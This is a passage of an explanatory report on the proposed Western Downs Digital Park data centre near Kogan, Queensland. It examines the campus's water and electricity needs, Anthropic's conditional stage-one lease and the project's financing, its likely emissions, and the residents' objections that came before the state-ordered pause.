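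Rainwater would be the preferred source once the campus was running, supplemented by recycled water and an existing dam. This looks feasible in an ordinary year. With 600 mm of rain, a single-storey building with a 36,000 square metre roof could collect up to 21.6 ML, more than three times the 6.0 ML needed annually. A two-storey building with the same floorspace would collect half as much, and would fall slightly short of the annual need in a year with only 300 mm of rain. In a drought, the campus could therefore depend on stored and recycled water. Farmers were already asking in September where the water would come from.

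At an illustrative 40 litres per animal a day, 24,000 cattle at the feedlot would drink 960 kL a day, more than 14 times the campus's daily use. Replacing them could therefore reduce water use on the property, although the cattle might move elsewhere in the district.

Construction would use much more water each day than operation. The application estimates a peak of 322 kL a day, plus up to 200 kL for dust control and other building work, for the total of 522 kL that Craze reports. The 322 kL is about 215 litres for each of the 1,500 workers, close to ordinary household use, so the village may account for most of it. If demand averaged half the combined peak over four years, construction would use about 380 ML, as much as the finished campus would use in almost 16 years.

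The cooling loops would add 107.6 ML across the four stages. Filling and flushing one building's loop would take more water than the building normally uses in four years, and more than its roof could collect in an average year. Neither w.media nor Craze identifies a specific source for this water or the construction supply.

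## Anthropic's lease of September 2026 and its role in the project

The project gained its first customer one month after the council received the application. On 16 September 2026, Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, told parliament that Anthropic had signed an agreement that day for its first Australian data centre. He expected the campus to open in 2027 and said the deal would add energy to the grid and respect the community, according to *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. Reuters could not immediately reach Anthropic for comment.

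Crisafulli had met Anthropic in the United States, and The Queenslander described the result as a deal between the company and the Queensland government. More detailed reports describe a lease of space in the developer's project. The state promoted the agreement, but these reports do not suggest that it signed the lease or guaranteed approval.

### Stage one, with conditions

Anthropic signed lease papers for stage one of the campus, according to Sean. Stage one is a single building with an IT load of 360 MW, a quarter of the four-building total. Dunya News describes Anthropic leasing "a data centre" at the park, which fits a lease of one building.

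Other reports imply a project six times as large. *Anthropic заключила первое соглашение об аренде ИИ ЦОД в Австралии* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters story, describes a lease of a 2.16 GW campus, and *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the same figure. That figure matches the six-building electrical design, which is larger than what Zerra has asked the council to approve. The best estimate of Anthropic's share is therefore 360 MW, although this number comes from the planning documents, not the lease. Anthropic could have taken only part of the building, or an option on later ones.

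The detail about stage one comes from a market newsletter, but Sean's sources include a stock exchange notice by Dexus, a property group that backs one of the project's developers. Dexus issued *Australian Data Centres* (2026), a notice about the Western Downs Digital Park, on the day of the lease.

Even 360 MW would be a very large lease for Australia. *Built to scale*, an industry report by the law firm Allens, puts the country's largest data centre contract at 555 MW, which the operator CDC won recently. The previous record, from April, was 250 MW.

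The lease is conditional, and on 26 November Sean was still waiting for news that the parties had met its conditions. He does not link the conditions to particular approvals, but they may resemble those in an "agreement for lease", which tenants often sign for a building that does not exist yet. The developer promises to build to a set specification, and the tenant promises to take the lease once the developer has planning permission, a grid connection and finance. These agreements commonly include a cut-off date after which one or both sides can withdraw.

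Anthropic hopes to start using the building in 2027, which was already ambitious in September. The developer's economic assessment assumed that the campus would take four to six years to build, or 12 to 18 months for each building if Zerra builds them one after another. Each building could take longer if the stages overlap. Even at 12 months, work would have to start by the end of 2026 for the whole building to open by the end of 2027, and the pause rules out starting by then. Anthropic could still move in before the whole building is finished if Zerra completed it one computer hall at a time.

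### How an anchor lease pays for a building

In a typical data centre lease, the developer builds and owns the data centre. The tenant installs its own computers and pays rent for many years, usually based on the power capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. AAP's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement as the company's first long-term lease in Australia.

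Lenders want this commitment because a data centre costs a lot to build before it earns anything. A quarter of the campus's A$14.5 billion construction cost is about A$3.6 billion. If, for illustration, lenders supplied 70% of that at 7% interest, the owner would owe about A$178 million a year in interest alone. Few banks would take that risk on a building with no tenant in a cattle district. They can lend against a signed lease because the rent is expected to cover the interest and repayments. The first lease may also help pay for shared works, such as roads, which would make later buildings easier to finance.

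The lender's risk then depends heavily on whether the tenant can keep paying. Anthropic raised this problem in a confidential tender for Australian capacity, which the Australian Financial Review obtained. According to w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the tender documents that credit agencies rated it below investment grade, meaning they saw a relatively high risk of default. It asked bidders to explain how they would finance the project with such a tenant. Lenders facing that risk can charge more interest, require the owners to put in more of their own money, or ask for a guarantee from a financially stronger company.

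Anthropic has since listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on 19 November, at US$83 a share, which valued it at roughly US$1.5 trillion, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026). The listing makes it easier for Anthropic to raise money, especially while its share price is high, but does not guarantee that it will be able to pay rent in the 2030s.

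The tender sought a campus of more than 1.4 GW, with at least 1 GW running by the end of 2027. Anthropic estimated that a project of this size would need US$12–15 billion in debt and equity, or about A$17–21 billion at the exchange rate implied by figures in ServerNews. That is closer to the A$14.5 billion construction cost at Kogan than to the A$31.9 billion estimate for the whole investment. AAP's statement that Zerra has already "forked out about $30 billion" cannot be right, because the company does not yet have permission to build.

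It is unclear whether the Kogan lease resulted from this tender. W.media names CDC, AirTrunk, NEXTDC, IREN and Stack Infrastructure among the developers Anthropic approached, but not Zerra. However, the capacity Anthropic wanted is very close to that of the whole Kogan campus, and the newspaper expected that Anthropic might divide the work among several providers. If stage one is part of that plan, it would supply just over a third of the 1 GW Anthropic wanted by the end of 2027.

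### Who owns the project

Sean reports that Zerra is developing the campus with Australian Data Centres and Macquarie Capital. Constantin describes Macquarie Capital, an arm of the Australian financial group Macquarie, as a backer of the project.

| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Zerra DC | Developer, owned by the investment firm AGP |
| WDDP Pty Ltd | Zerra's project company, which made the application |
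| Australian Data Centres | Development partner, backed by Dexus |
| Macquarie Capital | Development partner or financial backer |
| Wambo Cattle Company | Landowner |
| Anthropic | Anchor tenant for stage one |

These accounts do not give each partner's share of the project or name its lenders, and some of the money may still have to come from elsewhere. New Project Media's *Dexus-backed data centre platform seeks capital partners* reported that Australian Data Centres was seeking outside investors in its projects, and that medium-sized infrastructure funds had looked at the business. The search was for the company's projects in general, so it may not have included Kogan.

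From what is known, Anthropic is a tenant in the project rather than a partner in a joint venture. Partners in a joint venture normally contribute capital and share control, profits and losses, whereas a tenant pays rent to use a building. If the campus lost money, the owners would bear the loss, and Anthropic would owe only what its lease required. The term "joint venture" might describe the arrangement between Zerra and its partners, if each of them owns part of the project.

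The tender documents indicated that Anthropic was prepared to share development risk where a partner had not yet secured a suitable site. It could do this as a tenant, without becoming an owner, for example by agreeing to cover some of the costs if a project failed to win approval. There is no public evidence that it did so at Kogan.

Anthropic also has a venture with a different part of Macquarie. On 10 August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and funds run by Macquarie Asset Management will own Theseus and provide most of the equity for each project. Theseus will focus on the United States at first, and the announcement does not mention Kogan. The division of roles is similar, however, with investors owning the buildings and Anthropic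 as the anchor tenant.

### Anthropic's agreement with the federal government

Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian Government on 1 April 2026, more than five months before the lease. It was the first such arrangement under the National AI Plan. The company said that day that it was "exploring investments in data centre infrastructure and energy throughout the country", according to The Standard's *AI giant Anthropic says exploring Australia data centre investments*.

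Ayres and Charlton, in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, welcomed Anthropic's commitment to align any future Australian operations with the federal expectations of data centre developers. The memorandum also states that Australia needs more energy supply and transmission, with a focus on firmed renewable power, and that Anthropic intends to discuss its infrastructure plans with the government as it expands. w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* (2026) lists safety and research as other areas of cooperation.

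Oladimeji (2026), in *Anthropic Considers Investment in Australian Data Center Infrastructure*, wrote only that Anthropic "may" invest in data centres and energy under the agreement. Memoranda of understanding normally record intentions and are not legally binding, so this one probably gives the government little more than a public statement to hold Anthropic to. Anthropic had previously shown a general interest in Australia, and the lease committed it to a particular building.

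Officials also consulted Anthropic while developing the expectations that the company promised to follow, according to briefing papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Governments routinely consult businesses that their policies will affect, so this alone is not evidence that Anthropic weakened the expectations.

### Why the company wants capacity in Australia

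The Kogan building would be a small part of Anthropic's worldwide expansion. A ServerNews headline from September put the company's computing agreements over 11 months at US$517 billion for 14.8 GW. Stage one at Kogan would equal about 2.4% of that capacity, and all four buildings just under 10%. Constantin mentions a separate US$45 billion deal with the computing provider Nscale in the United States.

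Anthropic's interest in Australia extends well beyond Kogan. Internal New South Wales government emails showed that it was interested in up to 5 GW of data centre capacity in that state alone, about three times Australia's existing capacity, according to *AI giant Anthropic wanted massive data centre capacity in NSW*, from the United States Studies Centre (USSC), a research institute in Sydney. Olivia Shen of the USSC said that Australia's land, renewable energy and stable democracy attracted American AI companies. She also thought that regulatory uncertainty and local opposition to data centres in the United States gave Anthropic a reason to spread its computing abroad. The company has now also met strong local opposition at Kogan.

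Anthropic's competitors are also securing Australian sites. OpenAI is an anchor customer for a campus that the operator NEXTDC plans at Eastern Creek in Western Sydney, according to Austrade's *Global AI leaders bet on Australia's success*. The campus's first phase is due in late 2027, about when Anthropic hoped to be operating at Kogan.

According to AAP, Anthropic intends to use the Kogan building to run Claude for customers, which is called inference. ServerNews, citing unnamed sources, reports that the company does not plan to train models there. Running Claude on computers in the region can give Australian users faster answers.

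Because the lease is for inference, it is also separate from a dispute over copyright. Training a model involves copying large amounts of text and other material, often without the creators' permission. Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’* reported that the federal government had ruled out the copyright changes Anthropic would need to train its models in Australia. Running a finished model there does not require those changes.

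Critics still see a connection between data centre investment and copyright law. In the Australian Greens' *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI* (2026), published in July, Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, accused Anthropic of continuing to lobby against copyright protections and said it should pay for the material it uses. Professor Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that data centre investments had given companies leverage over copyright law. The day before Anthropic signed the lease, senators saw a leaked government document about letting creators opt out of AI training. Hanson-Young argued that AI companies should have to ask for consent instead. The document shows that the government was still considering changes to the law, but not that data centre investments had influenced the government.

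### Promises on electricity, water and communities

In the Theseus announcement, Anthropic promised to cover any electricity price increases that consumers would otherwise face because of the venture's data centres, in line with commitments it had made earlier in 2026. This is its clearest promise on power prices, but the announcement does not extend it to data centres outside the venture, such as the one at Kogan. A similar promise for Kogan would need an agreed method for estimating what Queenslanders would have paid without the campus. Such an estimate would be difficult because fuel costs, weather and power station breakdowns also affect prices.

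Most of the specific promises about Kogan come from the developer, Zerra. According to ServerNews, Zerra would sign contracts to buy renewable power and pay its own grid connection costs instead of passing them on to existing customers. Zerra's planning documents say the campus would not compete with the community for water because it would rely mostly on air cooling. In November, a Zerra spokesperson told Reuters the company was expanding its work with the community and planned to report on the changes people wanted.

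These promises leave important details open. A contract for renewable power adds to supply only if it helps to finance a new wind or solar farm, and paying for a grid connection does not cover a rise in the wholesale price of electricity. A report on what residents want does not commit Zerra to making the changes they ask for.

In September, Liza Balmain, a farmer and spokesperson for Save our Darling Downs, told the news agency AAP, in a story that The Queenslander carried, that a larger local population would need water in addition to what the data centre used. She also objected that the project relied on "assurances from the premier and the council". Her second point is largely correct legally, because the federal expectations are not binding, the memorandum probably is not either, and residents generally cannot enforce a private lease between two companies.

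Conditions attached to a council approval would be stronger than the promises, because they would bind the owner and anyone who later bought or occupied the site, including Anthropic as a tenant. Future federal standards could also make some of the promises compulsory, but only if the standards applied to projects already seeking approval.

### What the pause puts at risk for Anthropic

The pause does not cancel the lease. Anthropic and the project said in a joint statement that they were confident they would continue to work with the state.

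The most likely effect on Anthropic is delay. If Zerra won approval and started work in mid-2027, construction would take 12 to 18 months and finish between mid-2028 and the end of that year. An appeal could delay it further. A long enough delay could push the project past any cut-off date in the lease, allowing Anthropic or the developer to withdraw or renegotiate. New requirements on power, water or community benefits could also raise the developer's costs, and the developer could pass some of that increase on to Anthropic through its rent.

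The pause does not threaten Claude's existing service in Australia. Australian companies were already using Anthropic's models before Anthropic signed its first lease there, w.media reported in July. Anthropic could also install the processors intended for Kogan at other sites if those sites had enough power and space. That would protect its worldwide capacity but leave its plan for a large Australian base behind schedule.

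The developers have more at risk than Anthropic, which has many other computing agreements. Zerra and its partners need this site and a tenant able to support its financing. If Anthropic withdrew, the developers would probably have to find another large tenant before lenders would fund the first building.

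## Electricity demand, power prices and emissions

News reports give the campus's power needs as 1.44 GW, 2.16 GW or 3.24 GW. All three figures come from the planning documents, but they describe different numbers of buildings and different kinds of demand, so using the wrong one can make the project seem more than twice as large as it is.

### Three figures from two designs

Zerra has applied for four buildings with a combined IT load of 1.44 GW. The HDR engineering report in the same application describes six buildings, with 2.16 GW of IT load and 3.24 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of total facility demand, according to w.media. The usable power in gigawatts is normally a little lower than the GVA figure.

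HDR's total load is 1.5 times its IT load. The first building's 540 MVA substation has the same ratio to that building's IT load, so the engineers probably used this ratio throughout. Four buildings would then have a total load of 2.16 GVA. The figure "2.16" can therefore refer to the IT load of six buildings or the total load of four.

MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) gives a peak capacity of 2.16 GW for four data halls of 360 MW each. The computers in four such halls would draw 1.44 GW, so the 2.16 GW figure can only be total demand. The 3.24 GW in Howland is the total for six buildings, 50% more than the four buildings now before the council would need.

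The ratio of 1.5 is a guide to the size of the grid connection. Average demand would be lower.

### A fifth or a quarter of the state's electricity

If the computers in the four buildings ran constantly at full load, they would use 34.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. MacroBusiness reports that the whole campus could draw up to 47 GWh a day, an average of 1.96 GW, or about 17 terawatt-hours (TWh, 1,000 GWh) a year. For the campus to use that much, cooling and losses would have to add 36% to the computers' own use, which is high for a new data centre but possible for an air-cooled one in a hot district. If they added 25%, the campus would use 43 GWh a day.

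MacroBusiness puts Queensland's current consumption at around 170 GWh a day. The table compares each case with that figure and gives the number of homes that would use the same amount of electricity. The home count assumes 5,024 kilowatt-hours a year per home, a benchmark for the Energex network in south-east Queensland that Sunshine Coast News (2026) applied to a much smaller data centre.

| Case | Steady power | Per day | Per year | Share of Queensland's current use | Equivalent homes |
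|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One building, computers only | 0.36 GW | 8.6 GWh | 3.2 TWh | 5% | 0.6 million |
| Four buildings, computers only | 1.44 GW | 34.6 GWh | 12.6 TWh | 20% | 2.5 million |
| Whole campus, as MacroBusiness reports | 1.96 GW | 47 GWh | 17.2 TWh | 28% | 3.4 million |
| Four buildings at maximum demand | 2.16 GW | 51.8 GWh | 18.9 TWh | 30% | 3.8 million |
| Six buildings at maximum demand | 3.24 GW | 77.8 GWh | 28.4 TWh | 46% | 5.6 million |

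The two maximum-demand rows are ceilings, since they treat volt-amperes as watts and assume that every hour is as demanding as the worst one.

*Bowen test* (Hannam, 2026) reported analysts' warning that the project could take up to a fifth of the state's grid. That share matches the demand from the four buildings' computers alone. MacroBusiness's "about a quarter" matches the whole campus, although 47 GWh is closer to 28%. Both shares compare the campus with Queensland's current use. Once running, the campus would add to the state's total, and 47 GWh would be about 22% of that larger amount, so "a fifth" and "a quarter" can describe the same campus.

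The 170 GWh figure is rounded, and excluding the rooftop solar power that households use themselves would lower it and raise every share in the table. Even so, either claim is reasonable for four buildings at full load, though neither describes the near future. The building that Anthropic appears to have leased would use roughly 5% to 7% of the state's current consumption.

Joe Rafalowicz, head of climate and energy at Greenpeace Australia Pacific, told Howland that the data centre would use more energy than six million homes. Only the six-building design, drawing its maximum 3.24 GW all year, would come close to that, and it would match six million homes if each used about 4,700 kilowatt-hours a year. So Greenpeace seems to have assumed this design and constant maximum demand. For the smaller project in the application, 3.4 million homes is a fairer upper estimate.

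MacroBusiness, by contrast, overestimates average household use. It equates 47 GWh a day with the consumption of about 1.5 million average households, which implies that each uses about 11,400 kWh a year, more than twice the Energex benchmark.

The Climate Council, an Australian climate campaign group, compares the campus with the Tomago aluminium smelter in New South Wales, the country's largest electricity user. The group's *Seizing the opportunity to do data centres right* puts the campus's demand at up to 3.24 GW, over three times the smelter's. On the same basis, the four buildings would need more than twice as much power as the smelter.

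### Where the power would come from

Zerra plans to draw on both nearby generation and the transmission network. A grid-connected data centre takes power from the same pool as every other customer, and its contracts determine which generators it pays, so the campus would not necessarily run on the output of the several power stations next door.

Queensland's existing power stations could produce more than they do. The Queensland Conservation Council (QCC), an environmental group, found that the state's coal and gas-fired stations generated less in 2025 than in any year since 2001, and that the gas-fired stations ran at under 14% of their capacity. But many gas-fired stations exist mainly to cover evening peaks and windless days. Running them around the clock for a data centre would burn expensive fuel and leave less capacity in reserve. Coal stations cost less to run but are ageing, and the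 Climate Council points out that their unplanned outages have contributed to some of the worst price spikes in recent years.

The battery-backed equipment in the plans can smooth sudden swings in demand and keep computers running until back-up generators start, but batteries could not power the campus for long. The Western Downs Battery, which serves the grid in the same region, can store up to 1,080 megawatt-hours, according to Open Electricity's *Western Downs*. That would meet the campus's average demand for 33 minutes. QCC counted seven large batteries that joined the Queensland grid in 2025, and together they could meet that demand for about an hour and 40 minutes.

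The back-up generators would normally run only during tests and power cuts. Howland reports that Zerra has not ruled out a gas power station on the site, which would be a much bigger undertaking. It could meet much of the new demand without drawing on the grid, but the five-year wait for gas turbines is too long for a first building due in 2027. W.media's description of the application does not list a power station, so one would probably need separate planning permission. The power station would also compete with existing ones for gas.

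Zerra has also promised contracts for renewable power. Matching 17 TWh a year with solar alone would take about 7.8 GW of panels, if they averaged a quarter of their maximum output. Maintaining that supply through 14 hours of low sun and darkness would take around 27 GWh of storage, more than eight times what the seven batteries of 2025 can hold. Adding wind farms would reduce the panels and storage needed, because wind farms also generate at night.

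Reports on Zerra's promise name no wind farm, battery, supplier or quantity, so it is hard to judge how much new supply would come with the campus. Another developer, Firmus, has been more specific. AltEnergy's *Three data centre projects in three states with three differing power plans* describes a 12-year agreement that Firmus signed in June for 600 MW of firm electricity, mainly for a planned expansion in South Australia. The deal supports a new battery with four hours of storage.

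### The Climate Council's emissions estimate

The campus could add 8.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, more than the Stanwell coal power station emits, according to the Climate Council's *POLLUTION PIPELINE* (2026). The Climate Council and the Carbon Zero Initiative analysed nine large proposals, seven that would use the grid and two that would have their own gas-fired power stations, according to The Queenslander's *Dirty data* (2026). They put the total at 39.7 million tonnes. Howland reports that the Climate Council ranked Western Downs as the most polluting.

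The estimate describes what could happen if developers added no renewable power or storage to match their demand, and is not a forecast of what Zerra will do. The Climate Council notes that Australian data centre operators voluntarily offset 70% of their energy use with renewables. If the campus did the same with power from new wind and solar farms, its emissions would be closer to 2.5 million tonnes.

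The comparison with Stanwell also mixes two kinds of emissions. The coal station's figure is what it emitted directly in 2024–25, while the campus's figure is mostly a modelled share of emissions from other companies' power stations in 2035. The Climate Council calls the comparison "illustrative only" for this reason.

Western Downs' first place in the ranking may depend on the number of buildings. If the estimate uses the 3.24 GW that the Climate Council gives elsewhere, it assumes six buildings, and four would produce about 5.5 million tonnes. Three Victorian proposals together account for 17.7 million tonnes, so the largest must produce at least 5.9 million, which would put it ahead of Western Downs with four buildings. If the estimate already assumes four buildings, Western Downs stays first.

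The campus's emissions would depend heavily on the fuel used to power it. A 2 GW data centre running constantly on gas would emit about 7.5 million tonnes a year, according to an opinion article in Renew Economy about a gas-powered project in the Northern Territory. At the same rate, the Western Downs campus would emit about 7.3 million tonnes a year if it used 47 GWh a day, not counting gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. Coal power typically emits about twice as much as gas for the same electricity, so a campus supplied only by coal could emit around 15 million tonnes a year.

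The consultancy Mandala estimated that 1.9 GW of additional computing for overseas customers would cause 3.2 million tonnes of emissions if Australia hosted it in 2030, against 11.9 million elsewhere, according to W.Media's *Australia could cut AI emissions by exporting compute, Mandala says*. The Australian figure is less than half the Climate Council's estimate for a campus of similar size, and it requires cleaner electricity than Queensland's coal and gas stations produce. The comparison with other countries also assumes that the computing would otherwise happen elsewhere. That is plausible for a company expanding as fast as Anthropic, but avoiding emissions overseas would not help Australia meet its own emissions targets.

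### How the state and the developer reply

The Queensland government does not accept that new demand must come with new renewable power. Janetzki, the state's energy minister, told the Australian Clean Energy Summit that a 100% mandate would rule out "more commercial outcome possibilities", Renew Economy reported. He supported wind and solar where they made commercial sense but wanted data centres to be able to choose gas too. In late September, a week after Anthropic signed its lease, Hannam (2026) reported in *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas* that the premier was still "firm" on using those fuels.

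Janetzki's argument is mainly about cost. A developer free to choose any power source can pick the cheapest, and excluding some sources can only narrow that choice. This reasoning applies only to the developer's own bill. Other customers may pay more if the developer's cheapest option is to buy the output of a power station that already supplies them.

Zerra has responded to concerns about power mainly by promising to buy renewable electricity and pay for its own grid connection. After the pause, Zerra and Anthropic said in a joint statement that the Western Downs was one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure. The passages The Queenslander quoted were about jobs and working with government, not emissions or power bills.

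### How a large customer can raise other people's bills

Queensland belongs to the National Electricity Market, the main grid of eastern and southern Australia. Every five minutes, the market operator accepts generators' offers, starting with the cheapest, until there is enough power to meet demand. The last offer it needs generally sets the price for all electricity sold in the state during those five minutes.

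Suppose other customers need 7,000 MW, and power stations can supply up to 8,000 MW at A$80 a megawatt-hour. Beyond that, gas-fired stations charge A$150. If the campus adds 1,960 MW, demand passes 8,000 MW, gas sets the price, and the other customers pay A$490,000 more an hour for the same amount of electricity. On a sunny day with spare solar power, the campus might not change the price. Evenings are more difficult because solar output falls while households cook and run their air conditioners.

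Retailers buy much of their electricity in advance, so a rise in wholesale prices would reach household bills gradually. The Climate Council reports that wholesale power makes up about 40% of a typical household bill, and that wholesale prices across the main grid could be 20% higher on average by 2035 if new renewables and storage do not match data centre growth. If retailers passed on the full increase, bills would rise by about 8%, or A$160 a year for a household that now pays A$2,000.

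The 20% comes from 2025 modelling by the consultancy Baringa and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), the federal government's green investment bank. It is an average for data centre growth across the main grid, not an estimate of the Western Downs campus's effect. CEFC's *Getting the balance right* puts the operational capacity of all Australian data centres at 2.2 to 3.2 GW in 2035, most of it in Sydney and Melbourne. If that range refers to average demand, the campus's 1.96 GW would be 61% to 89% of the national total. CEFC's *Data centre boom to reshape Australia's energy future* gives a range of 4.7 to 7.4 GW, apparently for installed capacity. The four buildings' IT load would be 19% to 31% of that.

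The study did not account for such a concentration of demand in regional Queensland, so the local effect could be larger than the average. The market operator now expects data centres to use 13% of the main grid's electricity by 2036, up from about 3%. It had previously not expected demand to reach that level until 2050. However, the Climate Council acknowledges that companies will not build every data centre they propose.

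### How it could lower them

A large customer can also reduce what others pay. Much of the cost of power lines is fixed, so sharing it among more users can lower each one's share. If a transmission network cost A$1 billion a year and carried Queensland's current 62 TWh, it would cost 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adding the campus's 17 TWh would cut this to about 1.3 cents, if the campus paid the same rate and the network needed no expensive upgrades. The saving could disappear if the campus required new lines far from the site and other customers helped pay for them. Zerra's promise covers its own connection, which may not include those lines.

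Wholesale prices could also fall, but only if the campus added more supply than it used at the times that matter for prices. A new wind farm built under a contract with the campus would compete for other customers whenever it had spare power. Steady daytime demand can give solar farms a buyer for electricity they would otherwise waste, which makes new solar farms easier to finance.

Bleijie said in a statement about the pause that the government was making sure data centres "help lower power prices". This is stricter than the federal expectation that they not raise prices. A campus that only offset its electricity use over a year could still fail to meet it. Because higher prices also increase the profits of state-owned power stations, the state could return that money to households as rebates. But the campus would still have raised the price, and the rebates would depend on each year's budget.

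In *The Queensland LNP plan for coal-powered data centres*, Edis (2026) argued that prices will rise for everyone unless data centres pay for new renewables and storage. He put the cost of funding new coal power at A$20 billion "a pop". That figure does not apply to stations the state already owns, but these have limited spare power and will eventually need replacing. The Grattan Institute, an Australian policy research group, argues that the country is building generation, storage and transmission too slowly even without data centres. If so, the campus would worsen an existing shortage, which would remain even if the project were turned away.

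The Western Downs data centre's effect on power prices depends largely on whether new generation is built before the later buildings. The first building would use an average of about 0.49 GW if it took a quarter of the reported 47 GWh a day. Spare output from existing stations might cover that for a while without much effect on prices, but it is far less likely to cover all four buildings. A condition that allowed each later building only once new generation and storage were operating would protect other customers better than a promise to offset the power some years afterwards.

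The campus could also use less electricity during the most expensive hours. A 25% cut would free about 490 MW, nearly as much as the Western Downs Battery can deliver at full output. Companies can pause some AI training until power is cheaper, but Anthropic intends to use its building to answer customers' requests, which cannot wait until later in the evening. Anthropic would have to send some requests to data centres elsewhere, or Zerra would have to run the site on batteries for a few hours, which would require far more storage than a data centre normally keeps for emergencies.

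## Objections from residents and farmers, August to November 2026

The council received only five objections to the campus in the month before Anthropic was named as its tenant in mid-September, according to a public log that Reuters cited. Almost 600 submissions had arrived by 11 November, when the council stopped accepting them, so nearly all came in the last eight weeks.

Anthropic's name brought the project international attention and probably some of its opponents. The formal notice period would also have prompted submissions, because the applicant has to put up a sign on the land and write to neighbouring owners, some of whom may first learn of a project that way. The period lasts at least 15 business days, so one that ended on 11 November must have started by about 21 October.

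### The campaign groups and the petition

Two local groups spoke for opponents in the news coverage. Liza Balmain of Save our Darling Downs, named after the farming region around Dalby, was raising questions about water and power by 17 September. Angela Prenzler spoke for Western Downs Says Pause.

Lock the Gate, an alliance of farmers and environmentalists founded in 2010, had already campaigned for years against coal seam gas wells in southern Queensland. AAP's September and December reports on the Kogan project quote the other two groups but not Lock the Gate.

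A petition opposing the data centre gathered almost 25,000 signatures between August and the start of December, The Queenslander reported. The council's area has about 35,000 residents, according to Western Downs Regional Council's *Gas Market Review* (2025), a letter to the federal government. The signatures equal about 71% of that population, including children, so many signatories probably live elsewhere. They may still have a stake, because the campus could affect electricity prices across the state. But without a breakdown by postcode, the petition is weak evidence of what people in the Western Downs think.

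Signing a petition does not give anyone a right of appeal unless the petition reaches the council as a proper submission. According to Western Downs Regional Council's *Making a Public Submission for a Planning Application*, people who email a submission do not need to sign it but must give their residential address.

### 598 submissions or 627

Two published counts of the submissions differ. A filing lodged on behalf of Zerra and made public in the week of 16 November reported 598 submissions, of which 595 opposed the project or asked for a delay, two supported it and one was neutral. On 30 November, Howland (2026), in *State tells council to pause development decision on Western Downs Digital Park*, reported that 625 of 627 submissions objected or sought delays, but did not say who made that count.

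Zerra's filing leaves three submissions outside the critical group and Howland's count leaves two, so late submissions alone cannot explain the difference. Whoever made the higher count must have classified at least one submission differently or left it out, and may have grouped the neutral submission with the critics. The higher count could also include late or incomplete submissions that Zerra's consultants excluded, but that is a guess.

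The safer figure is 598, because it comes from a document about the application and has a full breakdown. The choice makes little difference to the overall result, since 99.5% of submissions were critical in one count and 99.7% in the other. An exact list would matter more in an appeal, where each person's rights depend on whether their submission was properly made.

Neither count separates people who want the council to refuse the project from people who want it to wait, so calling all 595 submissions "objections" is too strong. According to Reuters, those asking for a delay want the developers to clear certain environmental hurdles first. Some of them might accept the campus if the studies satisfied them, while people who want a refusal may think no condition could make it acceptable. Some who asked for a delay may have been waiting for the federal environmental decision, which came two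 weeks after submissions closed.

### How much the submissions show about local opinion

Only about a third of the submissions, roughly 200, came from people living within 200 km of the site, although Reuters' headline says that residents overwhelmingly oppose the data centre. The area within that radius is more than three times the size of the Western Downs and includes the city of Toowoomba, which has its own council. Even if each of the 200 came from a different Western Downs resident, they would represent about 0.6% of the region's population.

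Submissions to a council are also self-selected, and people who are content with a project rarely write one. Other data centre proposals have drawn similarly one-sided responses. In Perth, 1,836 of the 1,897 submissions on a three-storey centre that the developer GreenSquareDC proposed at Hazelmere were objections, according to The Urban Developer. The NSW Planning Portal lists 375 submissions on a project of about 90 MW in Lane Cove, Sydney. North Shore Lorikeet's *Community opposition to data centres is exploding. Where has it come from?* counted 359 letters against a Lane Cove proposal that appears to be the same one.

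| Project | Submissions | Critical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogan, count in Zerra's filing | 598 | 595 | 99.5% |
| Kogan, count in Howland | 627 | 625 | 99.7% |
| Lane Cove, Sydney | 375 | 359 | 96% |
| Hazelmere, Perth | 1,897 | 1,836 | 97% |

The Kogan figures include requests for delay, so they are not strictly comparable with the other two. Still, near-unanimous opposition seems to be normal when a council or state asks for comments on a contested data centre, and it does not mean that 99% of the Western Downs opposes this one. Only a survey of randomly chosen residents could measure opposition across the region.

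The submissions are better evidence of which problems people care about and how many might join an appeal. Only two people wrote in favour of the project, although politicians had promised the district 1,000 or more permanent jobs. Support may be broad, but in November few supporters felt strongly enough to make a submission.

### How Zerra answered the objectors

According to Reuters, the objectors' main concerns were water, housing, noise, damage to roads from construction trucks, and the campus's effect on electricity demand and prices. Zerra's filing accepted that a significant number of submissions raised "reasonable matters" about these issues and the project's scale. A later version of the Reuters story reported that a spokesperson said the submissions "reinforce that people want a greater say in how the project develops", and that Anthropic declined to comment.

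The reply was conciliatory but did not commit Zerra to any change. The more specific answers are in the design and the supporting reports that Zerra lodged in August, before most of the objectors wrote.

### Water and drought

Balmain worried as much about timing as about quantity. The district had enjoyed five good seasons since the drought that led to the Black Summer bushfires of 2019–20. She thought people had become complacent just as an El Niño, a Pacific climate pattern that often brings dry weather to eastern Australia, was taking hold. "If we were back in 2019," she told The Queenslander, people would be more willing "to put the brakes on". By late October the district was already dry. Whiteman (2026), in *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust as it eyes its Australian AI debut*, described the first rain in months falling as the mayor, Andrew Smith, drove to the site.

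Zerra says an air-cooled campus would need little water each day and could get most of it from rain, recycled water and an existing dam. This is a good answer to the common fear that evaporative cooling would drain the district's supply. It is less convincing on drought, because rainwater tanks and dams run low at the same time. It also leaves open where Zerra would get the much larger amounts it needs for construction and for filling the cooling loops. The council could require proof of a drought supply before each stage begins.

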